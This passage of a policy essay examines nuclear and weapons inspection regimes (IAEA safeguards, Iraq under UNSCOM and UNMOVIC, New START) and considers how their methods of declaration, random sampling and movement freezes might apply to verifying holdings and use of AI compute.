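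Short-notice random inspection requires the operator to declare its material before it knows whether inspectors are coming. Every day the operator enters the contents of new cylinders and assemblies into a secure computer, known as a mailbox, and cannot alter the entries later. It must then keep those items on site for an agreed number of days. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date, open the mailbox, pick items from the list and measure them. Because the operator could not tailor its declarations to the inspection, the measured items are a fair sample of all its declarations, and inspectors can draw conclusions about cylinders they never saw.

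If the operator could edit the mailbox, it would correct false entries when inspectors arrived. If it could ship items immediately after declaring them, it would remove the falsely declared ones before inspectors could check them. If it knew the inspection date in advance, it would declare honestly that week and cheat during the others.

Westinghouse tried the system at its large fuel plant in South Carolina for six months in 1993. Its staff filed daily declarations, and the IAEA carried out eight inspections. The preliminary summary, *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994), concluded that the key elements were feasible at a plant of that size. A later paper on the test adds that the inspectors arrived unannounced, usually straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office. The trial showed that a busy factory could accommodate the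 procedure, but like the British trials of challenge inspections, it did not show whether inspectors would catch cheating.

Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant less often if the operator holds its cylinders for longer. Boyer and colleagues calculated how many visits a moderately sized plant would need for a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Six visits a year would be enough if the operator held its cylinders for 32 days, ten if it held them for 20 days, fourteen for 14 days, and eighteen for 11 days. Multiplying the visits by the holding time gives about 200 days in each case, so inspectors can reach roughly half the year's cylinders. Boyer and colleagues favour ten to fourteen visits, because operators don't want to store cylinders for a month and the IAEA doesn't want to pay for eighteen trips.

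The authors also considered an operator that produces extra uranium from material it never declared. If it had understated its plant's capacity by 20 per cent, it would need 19 days to make a significant quantity, and undeclared cylinders would be connected to the machinery throughout. With r random visits over the 351 days on which it might try this, the chance that at least one falls within the 19 days is

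1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

which reaches 50 per cent at 13 visits. If the operator worked at half that speed, the cylinders would be connected for 38 days and about six visits would be enough. Cheating slowly makes each day's activity smaller but leaves the evidence in place for longer.

This calculation assumes that the cylinders will still be connected when the inspectors reach them. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras at the connection points, which the IAEA could switch on when it announced an inspection. The cameras would record any cylinder being disconnected during the notice period, which would make that period much less useful to a violator.

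### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything on the list. If N items are on it, k of them are false, and inspectors choose n at random, their chance of picking at least one false item is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only true items, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of detection.

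If two of 50 cylinders are false, inspectors who measure ten have a 36 per cent chance of detecting at least one false cylinder, since the chance of missing both is (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or 0.637. They would have to measure 15 cylinders for an even chance and 34 for a 90 per cent chance. If ten of the 50 were false, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 92 per cent of the time.

A violator chooses how many items to falsify, but the amount it wants to steal sets a minimum. To steal 75 kg of uranium-235 from cylinders that hold 25 kg each, an operator has to empty at least three. The IAEA uses this minimum to set its sample size. Smaller items help inspectors because a violator must falsify more of them to steal the same amount. Repeated inspections also help. If the operator in the first example kept two false cylinders on every list, inspectors would have about a 90 per cent chance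 of catching it at least once in five separate inspections.

The formula assumes that measuring a false item always exposes it. That is reasonable for an empty cylinder, but inspectors need laboratory analysis to find one that is short by 1 per cent. Their plans therefore combine many quick measurements with a few slow ones.

### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 10 April 1992. It sent its initial report on 4 May, almost four weeks before the deadline. It declared a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory" at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon. The laboratory was a large plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea admitted separating about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity, and said it had done so once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods.

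Inspectors made six visits between May 1992 and early 1993, wiping surfaces inside the plant and taking samples of plutonium and waste. The americium in plutonium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Separation removes the existing americium, and plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of a little over 14 years. About 5 per cent of it has decayed after one year and more than 13 per cent after three. Plutonium from a single operation should have a single age, but these samples had several, which implied that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either, so some of it must have come from producing plutonium that inspectors had not seen.

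This proved the declaration false but did not show how much plutonium was missing. It could have been grams or kilograms, and American intelligence agencies later thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. The IAEA hoped to narrow the range by examining more waste, since its volume and composition would help show how much fuel the plant had processed. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, which the North Koreans appeared to have disguised with earth and trees.

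On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general, asked to see both places under a special inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows when the information a state has provided is inadequate. A special inspection can take inspectors beyond the agreed parts of declared plants, but the state and the IAEA have to consult first, and the agreement sets no deadline in hours for the state to let them in. The IAEA had little experience of the procedure. It had carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, but at the new government's request.

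North Korea replied that the two places were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 25 February the IAEA's board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the board reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but the special inspection never took place.

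Some of the evidence was still inside the reactor. Inspectors could have measured fuel rods from known positions in the core to work out how long the fuel had been there and whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load. In May and June 1994, North Korea removed all of the roughly 8,000 rods and mixed them up, over the IAEA's objections. Inspectors could still see the rods in the cooling pond, but nobody could tell where in the core each one had been.

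Later that year the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plants and postponed the full accounting until an international consortium had built a large part of two new reactors, which it never did. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003) reports that in late December 2002 North Korea removed the seals from the pond, disabled the surveillance equipment and announced that it would expel the last two inspectors. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

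The safeguards system did well at detection. The early deadline had required North Korea to declare a quantity and a date, and a small number of samples contradicted both. North Korea probably underestimated what a laboratory could learn from a wipe, a mistake later governments have been less likely to make. The system failed afterwards, when North Korea refused to let inspectors into the waste sites. A 24-hour rule like the one in the Additional Protocol would have made that refusal clear sooner, but it wouldn't have got inspectors in if North Korea was prepared to leave the treaty to keep them out.

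### Kalaye Electric

Iran eventually let inspectors into a workshop in Tehran belonging to a company called Kalaye Electric. In February 2003 it acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but denied having used nuclear material there. Iran was not yet applying the Additional Protocol and argued that it had no duty to open the workshop. Inspectors got limited access in March, but Iran did not let them take environmental samples until August. By then workers had substantially altered the building, which Iran said it was converting from a storage facility into a laboratory.

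The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stocks. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride between 1998 and 2002. Inspectors had earlier found 1.9 kg of the compound missing from imported cylinders, and Iran had blamed leaking valves. It now said that it had used the missing material in the tests.

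About five months of renovation had therefore failed to remove the evidence. A single particle is enough for analysis, and particles settle in ducts, cracks and dust that a builder may miss. But inspectors could not tell from the samples who had enriched the uranium. Iran attributed the highly enriched particles to contamination on second-hand parts bought abroad, and by 2005 the IAEA had found that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the particles. In September 2005 the IAEA was still telling its board that, to settle other questions, it needed interviews and purchasing records that the protocol did not require Iran to provide.

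Enough demolition might also prevent sampling from detecting nuclear material. Iran razed another suspected site in Tehran, Lavizan-Shian, and removed soil before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors found no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that such work would have made any very hard to find.

### Applying these methods to compute

AI chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They can be counted individually and have serial numbers, while some plutonium sticks to the pipes of the plant that processes it. If 10,000 chips arrived at a data centre and 500 left, 9,500 should be there, and measurement error could not explain a shortfall. An owner could still borrow chips from another site before a count, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers or, as the IAEA does with fuel plants, visit several data centres at once.

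Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 of the agency's tools and considers what each might look like for AI. She rates a hardware inventory, modelled on the list of material that nuclear plants submit, as low in feasibility because no international body yet has the power to demand one. The rating is therefore a poor guide to what would be possible under a treaty that created such a body. She rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible, and a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping data as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The database could give inspectors reasons to doubt a declaration, but it would contain mostly what developers and suppliers had chosen to publish or failed to keep secret. Krawec therefore recommends comparing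 open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party measurements. Her ratings are her own judgements, and nobody has yet tried these tools on AI developers who want to deceive inspectors.

Conversion time is harder to apply to AI chips. Low-enriched uranium needs months of further work before it can be used in a bomb, but a chip that is serving customers can start training a forbidden model the same day, although the training run itself takes time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 FLOP as the usual threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second, half its low-precision figure. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the threshold, and 100,000 would need about a month. By the IAEA's logic,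 inspectors should check the larger cluster about ten times as often. Faster chips or lower-precision arithmetic would shorten both periods.

Locked declarations look transferable to AI compute. A data centre could record every day which jobs ran on which chips and send inspectors a hash of the record, which would commit the data centre to the contents without revealing them. Inspectors would later pick days at random and ask to see the original records. Instead of holding cylinders, the data centre would keep the data and saved copies of the model that a checker needs to rerun part of a job. Disk space is much cheaper than a month's storage for uranium cylinders, so the data centre could keep these files for a long time and inspectors could make few visits. If it kept everything for a year, one visit could sample the whole year.

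Inspectors at a fuel plant compare an entry in the mailbox with a cylinder, which is either full or not. In a data centre they would compare one file with another, and an operator with time to prepare could forge both. Locking the declaration would stop the operator from changing it later but would not ensure that it was true when submitted. Inspectors would therefore need tamper-evident logs of chip use or some other evidence that the operator had not written itself.

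Random selection would also work for computing jobs if inspectors sampled by chip-hours rather than by job. Suppose a company declares 1,000 jobs in a quarter and one of them is a disguised training run. Checking 100 jobs at random gives a 10 per cent chance of including it. But if that run used a fifth of all the chip-hours, inspectors could pick ten chip-hours at random, check which jobs used them, and have a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, chance of finding the run. Belfield describes a related proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with a run that its owner did not report, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

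The IAEA's most useful evidence in both North Korea and Iran was physical residue, and a data centre may have no equivalent. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that hasn't, and no one has shown that it contains anything like americium, from which an inspector could work out when the run took place. The finished model may survive, but its owner can copy it elsewhere and wipe the original. The fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 is a closer parallel, because the rods remained but the record of their positions was lost. If inspectors reached a data centre five months late, as the IAEA did at Kalaye Electric, they could still count the chips, but they would need records made at the time to learn what the chips had been doing.

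## Iraq's declarations of 1991 and 2002

North Korea kept inspectors out by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq did not have that option in 1991. It had invaded Kuwait the year before, an American-led coalition had driven its army out, and the ceasefire required it to disarm under inspection. Iraq faced shorter deadlines and had to give inspectors wider access than under the Chemical Weapons Convention or nuclear safeguards, so it is a good test of how much inspectors can establish with those two advantages.

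### Fifteen days to declare

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and any material or equipment for nuclear weapons. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect nuclear sites. UNSCOM could also inspect sites Iraq had not declared. Other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, including oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had met these requirements.

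Iraq met the deadline. On 18 April, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, it declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. It also said it had nothing nuclear to declare. The IAEA asked for clarification the next day, and on 27 April Iraq sent a list of nuclear material and facilities, as the agency recorded in *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). In May Iraq declared more chemical weapons.

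The first nuclear inspectors arrived on 14 May, 26 days after the original declaration, and went to the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Before the war, the IAEA had visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but the facilities Iraq had declared there covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Now the inspectors could see the whole site. Coalition aircraft had bombed every important building, and Iraqi workers had since stripped out the equipment, burned records, and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. After the inspectors left, workers levelled two of the most suspicious buildings.

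The workers had more trouble hiding the electricity supply. One of the levelled buildings had a 7.4-megawatt connection, far more than its declared use required, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). At another site, Tarmiya, a building with a supply of more than 100 megawatts had supposedly made transformers but lacked the machinery to make them. An owner who emptied a data centre would leave similar evidence, because removing the substation and cooling plant takes much longer than trucking away the servers.

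### The convoy at Falluja

Soon after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate uranium isotopes. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described them as 12 feet across and weighing 40 tons. The second inspection team set out to find them.

Intelligence first led the inspectors to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. Iraqi soldiers turned them away on 23 June and again on 25 June. When the soldiers let them in on 26 June, the equipment was gone, according to a caption in the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*.

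On 28 June the team went to a military camp at Falluja without telling the Iraqis where it was going. David Kay, the chief inspector, demanded entry and ordered that nothing be moved, but the soldiers refused to admit him. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, wrote that "after some minutes" drivers hurried to already loaded vehicles and began leaving by a southern exit (Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991)). According to Thorne, two inspectors saw the convoy from a water tower, and two others drove after it. They caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered, and took detailed photographs while soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras.

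The two visits allow a rare comparison of notice periods because Iraq was hiding the same equipment both times, within a single week. At Abu Ghraib, three days gave it ample time to do so. At Falluja it had no notice, but it still got the trucks moving within minutes because it had kept the magnets loaded. The surprise visit exposed the violation only because somebody was watching the back exit and the objects were too big to mistake for anything else. Photographs of closed trucks full of computer servers would have revealed much less.

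The inspectors did not get the equipment, but the photographs made it very hard for Iraq to deny having it. Under threat of further Security Council action, Iraq produced a third nuclear declaration on 7 July. In it, Iraq admitted working on several methods of enriching uranium and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA had not known about. Inspectors spent the rest of that month's visit checking the newly declared items, many of which Iraq had buried in the desert.

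In September another team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in Baghdad and found papers from the secret bomb programme. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park from 24 to 28 September for refusing to return the papers. One progress report described work on an implosion weapon, which Iraq had denied doing. Inspectors would have found this work hard to prove without the papers, because designing a bomb requires little equipment that has no other use.

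### What site visits missed

Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for four years, although inspectors could visit Al Hakam, the large desert plant at its centre. Iraq said that ten people had done some defensive research between 1985 and 1990, and that Al Hakam made animal feed. By early 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at the plant, but they could only show current activity, not the production in 1990 of about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and more than 8,000 litres of anthrax.

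UNSCOM's strongest evidence came from Iraq's purchases. A report to the Security Council in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995) described Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq acknowledged importing nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988 and said it was for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so it had bought almost two centuries' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. Hospitals normally receive growth medium in packages of up to 1 kg, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.

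UNSCOM then drew up a balance much like the one the IAEA uses for plutonium. It could find 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. It supported this with delivery documents that it later admitted it had "recreated". Other evidence also cast doubt on Iraq's account. Al Hakam had expensive air filters suited to work with infectious agents, and a foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax.

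On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but it denied ever putting the agents into weapons. The growth medium probably helped prompt the admission, though Iraq also hoped for an end to sanctions and had made its cooperation conditional on progress towards that. On 4 August it handed over what it called a full, final and complete disclosure, in which it repeated the denial.

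Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had run the weapons programmes for much of their existence, and the Iraqi government evidently expected him to talk. It invited Ekeus back to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for hiding everything, and withdrew the disclosure it had just submitted. On 20 August, as Ekeus was about to leave, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, UNSCOM found crates holding more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks and weapons components. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's report on these events, describes how Iraq's earlier declarations were discredited.

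| Subject | Iraq's earlier account | Account after August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Agents produced but never put into weapons | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled |
| VX nerve agent | Laboratory work from 1987 to 1988, then abandoned | Industrial production in a programme that ran from 1985 to 1990 |
| Missiles destroyed in 1991 | 89 | 83, with the false figure hiding Iraq's own production of engines |
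| Programme documents | All destroyed | Iraqi security services had collected and hidden important ones |

Iraq supplied much of the new account itself. UNSCOM still considered it incomplete, but it overturned some of the commission's earlier conclusions. As recently as June, UNSCOM had told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of the chemical and missile programmes and saw no pattern of concealment in the remaining uncertainties, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. After four years of inspections using cameras, air samplers, helicopters and a high-altitude aircraft, it had come close to accepting a false declaration in both areas. Inspectors had seen nothing at the sites to contradict the declaration, mainly because the remaining lies concerned past production, and the evidence of that was in files and people's memories.

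### Resolution 1441

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. The declaration also had to cover any chemical, biological and nuclear work that Iraq said was civilian. The IAEA and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, had to resume inspections within 45 days.

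Iraq had to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to sites, records and vehicles. Inspectors could interview officials in private and take them and their families abroad for the interviews. They also gained the authority to stop vehicles and aircraft from moving around a site, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002). At Falluja in 1991, drivers had ignored Kay's order to stop their vehicles.

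Inspections began on 27 November, so inspectors were already at work when Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December, a day early. The declaration was about 12,000 pages long, and much of it reproduced older declarations. In it, Iraq maintained that it no longer had any prohibited weapons. Hans Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 19 December that the declaration contained little new evidence on the unanswered questions. US Secretary of State Colin Powell declared the same day that Iraq was again in material breach.

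One omission from Iraq's submission was particularly damaging. A 1999 document in the submission had originally listed an import of about 650 kg of bacterial growth medium, but the table with that entry was missing. Blix told the Council in January that this looked deliberate, and to anyone who remembered the 17 tonnes, it looked like Iraq was repeating its earlier lie.

Iraq was much more forthcoming with access. Blix reported in January that Iraq had opened every site he had asked to see, all but one of them promptly. In February he reported that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew in advance where his teams were going. By the time inspectors withdrew in March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. The IAEA had carried out 237 more at 148 sites. Together they averaged nearly nine inspections a day.

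The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads for rockets. They also concluded, partly from flight tests that Iraq had declared, that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the permitted range. They were supervising the destruction of these missiles when the inspections ended. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. But an UNMOVIC working paper of March 2003 still listed about 100 unresolved disarmament issues, grouped into 29 clusters. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

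The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for the weapons. Its final report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and not resumed production, had got rid of its biological weapons in the early 1990s, and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. Over the following years, American troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, rockets and bombs, all made before 1991 and many of them badly corroded. Iraq's denial had therefore been wrong about leftover weapons and about missiles, but Iraq was right that it did not have the active stockpiles that the invading governments gave as a reason for war.

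### Why a true denial was hard to confirm

In June 1995 inspectors came close to accepting false accounts from Iraq. By early 2003 they could not confirm an Iraqi account that was largely true, and several governments had rejected it outright. Inspectors had better access in 2003, so access cannot explain the difference.

Iraq had created much of the problem in the summer of 1991, when it secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons and materials. Resolution 687 required international supervision of their destruction, and Iraq admitted what it had done only in March 1992, without reliable records. It then claimed to have destroyed weapons that it still had, including the six missiles. UNSCOM could dig up fragments, but it could not establish from them how many bombs had been in a pit or how much agent they had held. When an Iraqi air force document later suggested that Iraq had dropped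 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, nobody could say whether those bombs had never existed, had been destroyed in 1991, or were still in a warehouse.

Hussein Kamel told UN interviewers in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. He was right about the active stocks, but nobody could safely rely on his word. The UN kept the interview confidential, and the press published its contents only in early 2003.

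Could enough prompt inspections have settled the matter anyway? Suppose an analyst in late 2002 thought it 80 per cent likely that Iraq had a hidden stockpile, kept in one of 1,000 equally plausible places. Inspectors visit 411 of them and find nothing. If a visit to the right place would certainly have exposed the stockpile, the probability that it exists is now

0.8 × (1 − 0.411) / [0.8 × (1 − 0.411) + 0.2] ≈ 0.70

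The analyst has good reason to be less confident than before, but still thinks a stockpile is likely. To bring the probability below 10 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 973 of the 1,000 places and prevent anyone from moving the weapons to a place they had already checked. The numbers are invented, but real inspectors face a harder problem because they have no complete list of places to search.

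Prompt access therefore cannot, in general, prove that a country is hiding nothing. It comes closest for activities that need large, fixed facilities. A uranium enrichment programme like Iraq's first one required buildings, cranes and over 100 megawatts of power, so the IAEA's failure to find these in 2003 was strong evidence that no such programme existed. A few hundred artillery shells could fit in a farm shed, so failing to find them was much weaker evidence. Even the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, a friendly army controlling the country and many former officials in custody, needed over a year to reach its conclusions.

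A government or company that gives something up has to create evidence of this at the time, so that others can check it. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors in 1991, the inspectors could have counted them first. Similarly, if an owner scraps 5,000 AI chips without witnesses and keeps no proof, inspectors will have no way to tell years later whether the chips were shredded or moved to another building.

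## Data exchanges and inspections under New START

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases under the same rules, rather than relying on a body that inspected on behalf of many governments, as the OPCW, the IAEA and the UN commissions in Iraq did. The two governments took disputes to a joint commission.

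Reciprocal inspections give each side a reason to cooperate, because a government that turns inspectors away can expect to lose its own visits to the other side's sites. But no neutral party can rule on disputes, and either side can stop the inspections unilaterally, as Russia eventually did.

### The shared database

The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. Its Protocol gave each side 45 days, until 22 March, to hand over data on its forces as they stood when the treaty took effect. The database listed the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited. Each side then updated the full database every six months, with figures for 1 March and 1 September due within 30 days of those dates.

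Between updates, the two sides notified each other of most changes, such as the transfer of a missile to another base, within five days. Under START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, American inspectors had permanently monitored the Russian factory at Votkinsk, which makes mobile missiles. George W. Bush's administration agreed to end that monitoring, which stopped when START expired in December 2009, and Russia refused to restore it under New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch for it with national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence collection). The United States therefore had a record of each missile from the time it left the factory.

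Every missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, which its owner listed in the database. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let each side apply identifiers with its own technology but prohibited it from changing them. If a missile travelled in a launch canister, its owner had to mark both the first stage and the canister.

### Two types of inspection

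Each side could conduct 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases for land-based missiles, submarines or bombers that were ready for use. Inspectors there checked the number of warheads on a missile and any spare missiles at the base. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places that held only weapons not ready for use, such as storage depots and repair plants, or at sites that a side said it had stopped using.

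Inspectors had no right to visit places that had never been in the database, and the treaty provided nothing like a challenge inspection. If Russia had hidden missiles in an undeclared warehouse, the United States would have had to find them by national technical means. The treaty prohibited each side from interfering with those means or using concealment to defeat them.

The annex made it hard for either side to exclude a building from a declared site to avoid inspection. Each side had to supply scale diagrams showing the site's boundary and every structure meant for the weapons declared there. A side could remove a demolished building from the diagram by notifying the other side. If the building was still standing, the two sides first had to agree on the new boundary and on an inspection of the part to be removed.

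### From the airport to the silo

The Protocol and its annex set the following timetable. The times shown are for a case in which the inspecting side gives the minimum notice and both sides then take all the time allowed.

| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspecting side announces that a team is coming and names the airport where it will land |
| 32 | The team lands |
| 36 | The team must have named the site and the type of inspection |
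| 37 | The host must have restricted movement at the site |
| 60 | The host must have brought the team to the site |

The longest notice period was therefore 60 hours, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at an undeclared site. More importantly, the host had to stop moving things only one hour after learning which site the inspectors would visit. It could narrow down the possible sites earlier, because each airport served a particular group of them.

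The movement restrictions kept missiles, and vehicles or containers large enough to hold one, inside the site until inspectors could check them. A Russian mobile missile is more than 20 metres long, so staff could still leave by car. The annex left a gap at bases with several separate areas, because the restrictions did not apply to vehicles on the roads between areas until they reached one. The host also enforced the restrictions itself for up to 23 hours before the inspectors arrived, and during that time the other side depended on its satellites to notice a missile leaving.

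At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The host had to give its figures before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose, so a false figure for any missile risked detection. According to the Arms Control Association, the American official Rose Gottemoeller said in 2011 that the two countries were, for the first time, exchanging data on the actual number of warheads on their missiles.

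Inspectors also read the identifiers on the chosen missile and on every spare missile that had been at the site when the restrictions began, and compared them with the latest data. They brought tape measures, flashlights, seals and pocket calculators. They had to accept any measurement within 3 per cent of the declared dimension. They could not bring a camera, but when they had a question about an object or building, they could ask for a photograph, which their escort took with the host's camera and printed for the report.

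The team could go on to a second site without returning to the airport. It had to announce within four hours of landing that it meant to do so, but could wait to name the second site until it was finishing at the first.

### Why a false inventory was risky

Suppose a depot should hold ten missiles, but its owner has secretly sent two elsewhere. If inspectors only count missiles, the owner can borrow two from another depot and pass the inspection, but inspectors who also read identifiers will discover the substitution because the database lists the borrowed missiles at the other depot.

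A secretly built missile causes a similar problem. If it has a new identifier, inspectors will not find it in the database. If it carries a copy of a declared missile's identifier, the owner has to make sure that inspectors never see it where the declared missile should not be. The owner makes the identifiers and could easily forge one, but it has to keep the forgery consistent with years of reported movements that the other side may have watched by satellite.

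Late naming makes concealment more laborious. For example, a country might hide surplus missiles at three of its 15 depots. If inspectors chose depots at random for their eight Type Two inspections and had to name the site when they announced each visit, the country would need to clear a depot only once or twice a year. If they name the site later, the country does not know whether they are going to a depot or a submarine base, so to be safe it has to clear all three depots before each of the year's 18 inspections. Every convoy might appear on a satellite photograph. If the country leaves the missiles where they are, the eight random visits have an 83 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the three depots within a year.

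This is why 18 visits could be useful in a country as large as Russia, which had roughly 35 sites open to inspection. But the method could not detect a missile kept away from declared sites. Finding one depended on factory notices and satellites, which worked best for large missiles built at a few known plants.

### How the inspections ended

The two sides used almost their whole inspection quota for nine years. Each carried out 18 inspections in the first year, and they exchanged 1,800 notifications, or about five a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Over the treaty's life, they carried out 328 inspections, close to the 324 that nine years at the maximum rate would give, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

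Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the State Department replied that Russian inspectors had the visas, aircraft and flight routes they needed. In January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of breaching the treaty, by refusing inspections (Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023)).

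The following month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. Russia stopped sending notifications on 28 February, according to a State Department (2023) statement from that June. In return, the United States withheld its own notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but still reported missile launches and major exercises under two separate agreements from the late 1980s.

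Without inspections, American intelligence could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes a January 2025 assessment in which the State Department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to count.

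New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not accept. The Kremlin said the next day that Russia and the United States both saw a need to start talks quickly (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). The US government wanted China to join any new treaty, but China refused. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, pointed out that the three countries already had such a dialogue with Britain and France, and that it had produced no tangible results since 2010 (Arms Control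 Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)).

The bilateral system had no inspectors from third countries who could continue the visits, and each side responded to the other's refusal by withholding more of its own information. Even an international agency might not have kept the inspections going, since North Korea shut out the IAEA.

### Freezing a data centre

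Freezing movement would work reasonably well for AI chips. The company that declares 8,000 chips but keeps 10,000 has its surplus in 250 servers, which its crew can remove at 50 a day. Under New START's timetable, a crew that started as soon as the government announced an inspection could remove about 77 servers in the 37 hours before the freeze, leaving 173 servers with nearly 1,400 chips. If the crew waited to hear which site the inspectors had chosen, it would have one hour, enough to remove two servers.

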